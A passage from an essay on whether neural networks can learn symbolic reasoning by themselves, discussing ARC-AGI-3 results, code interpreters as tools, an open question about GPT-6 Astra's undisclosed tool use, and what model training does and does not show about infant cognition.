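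Advocates of learning had claimed that a network could learn to handle symbols from examples, without engineers designing the symbolic part, and this has also held up well. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where systems must run without the large commercial models, an early prize went to Tufa Labs, whose model played by writing and running its own code. ARC Prize reports the team's surprising observation that hand-designed tools made the model worse and that it did better when it could improvise. Tufa Labs later won the competition with a score of 72.6%. The models that wrote Python to generate Brainfuck had also found that method without being told.

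There is more reason to credit a Python interpreter than a mathematician's pencil, because the interpreter calculates. It can carry out a million steps without error, while the models of 2025 failed at the Tower of Hanoi when they had to write out a few hundred moves themselves. For long exact calculations, at least, the interpreter supplies an ability that the network lacks or has only unreliably. People also make mistakes in long calculations and use tools to avoid them, so needing an interpreter does not make a machine less like us.

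GPT-6 Astra's scores would be more informative if outsiders knew whether it used tools. The foundation provides none in its official tests, which suggests that a network with a good memory achieved the 99.9%. But the foundation acknowledges that a company's model may use its own tools that outsiders can't see. If Astra wrote and followed its symbolic rules without an interpreter, it would be the best evidence so far that a trained network can do such work by itself. If it secretly ran code, it would be another hybrid. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a run with all tools switched off.

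Marcus's 2020 programme recommended symbolic tools and also called for built-in frameworks for space, time and causality. No one has described such frameworks in the language models used in Schema. The models worked out from the grids which shapes were objects and what moved them, using what they had learned from text, images, programs and feedback. On this point the evidence favours the advocates of learning.

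But much of these models' training material was produced by people who use symbols, and it included a large share of the world's published programs and proofs. The models did not have to invent variables, loops or the idea of testing a hypothesis, because this material was full of examples. Their success shows that a network can learn such methods from the work of people who already use them. It is much weaker evidence about how a seven-month-old, who cannot read, comes to expect that objects persist, or about whether the child's brain needs some built-in structure to learn this.
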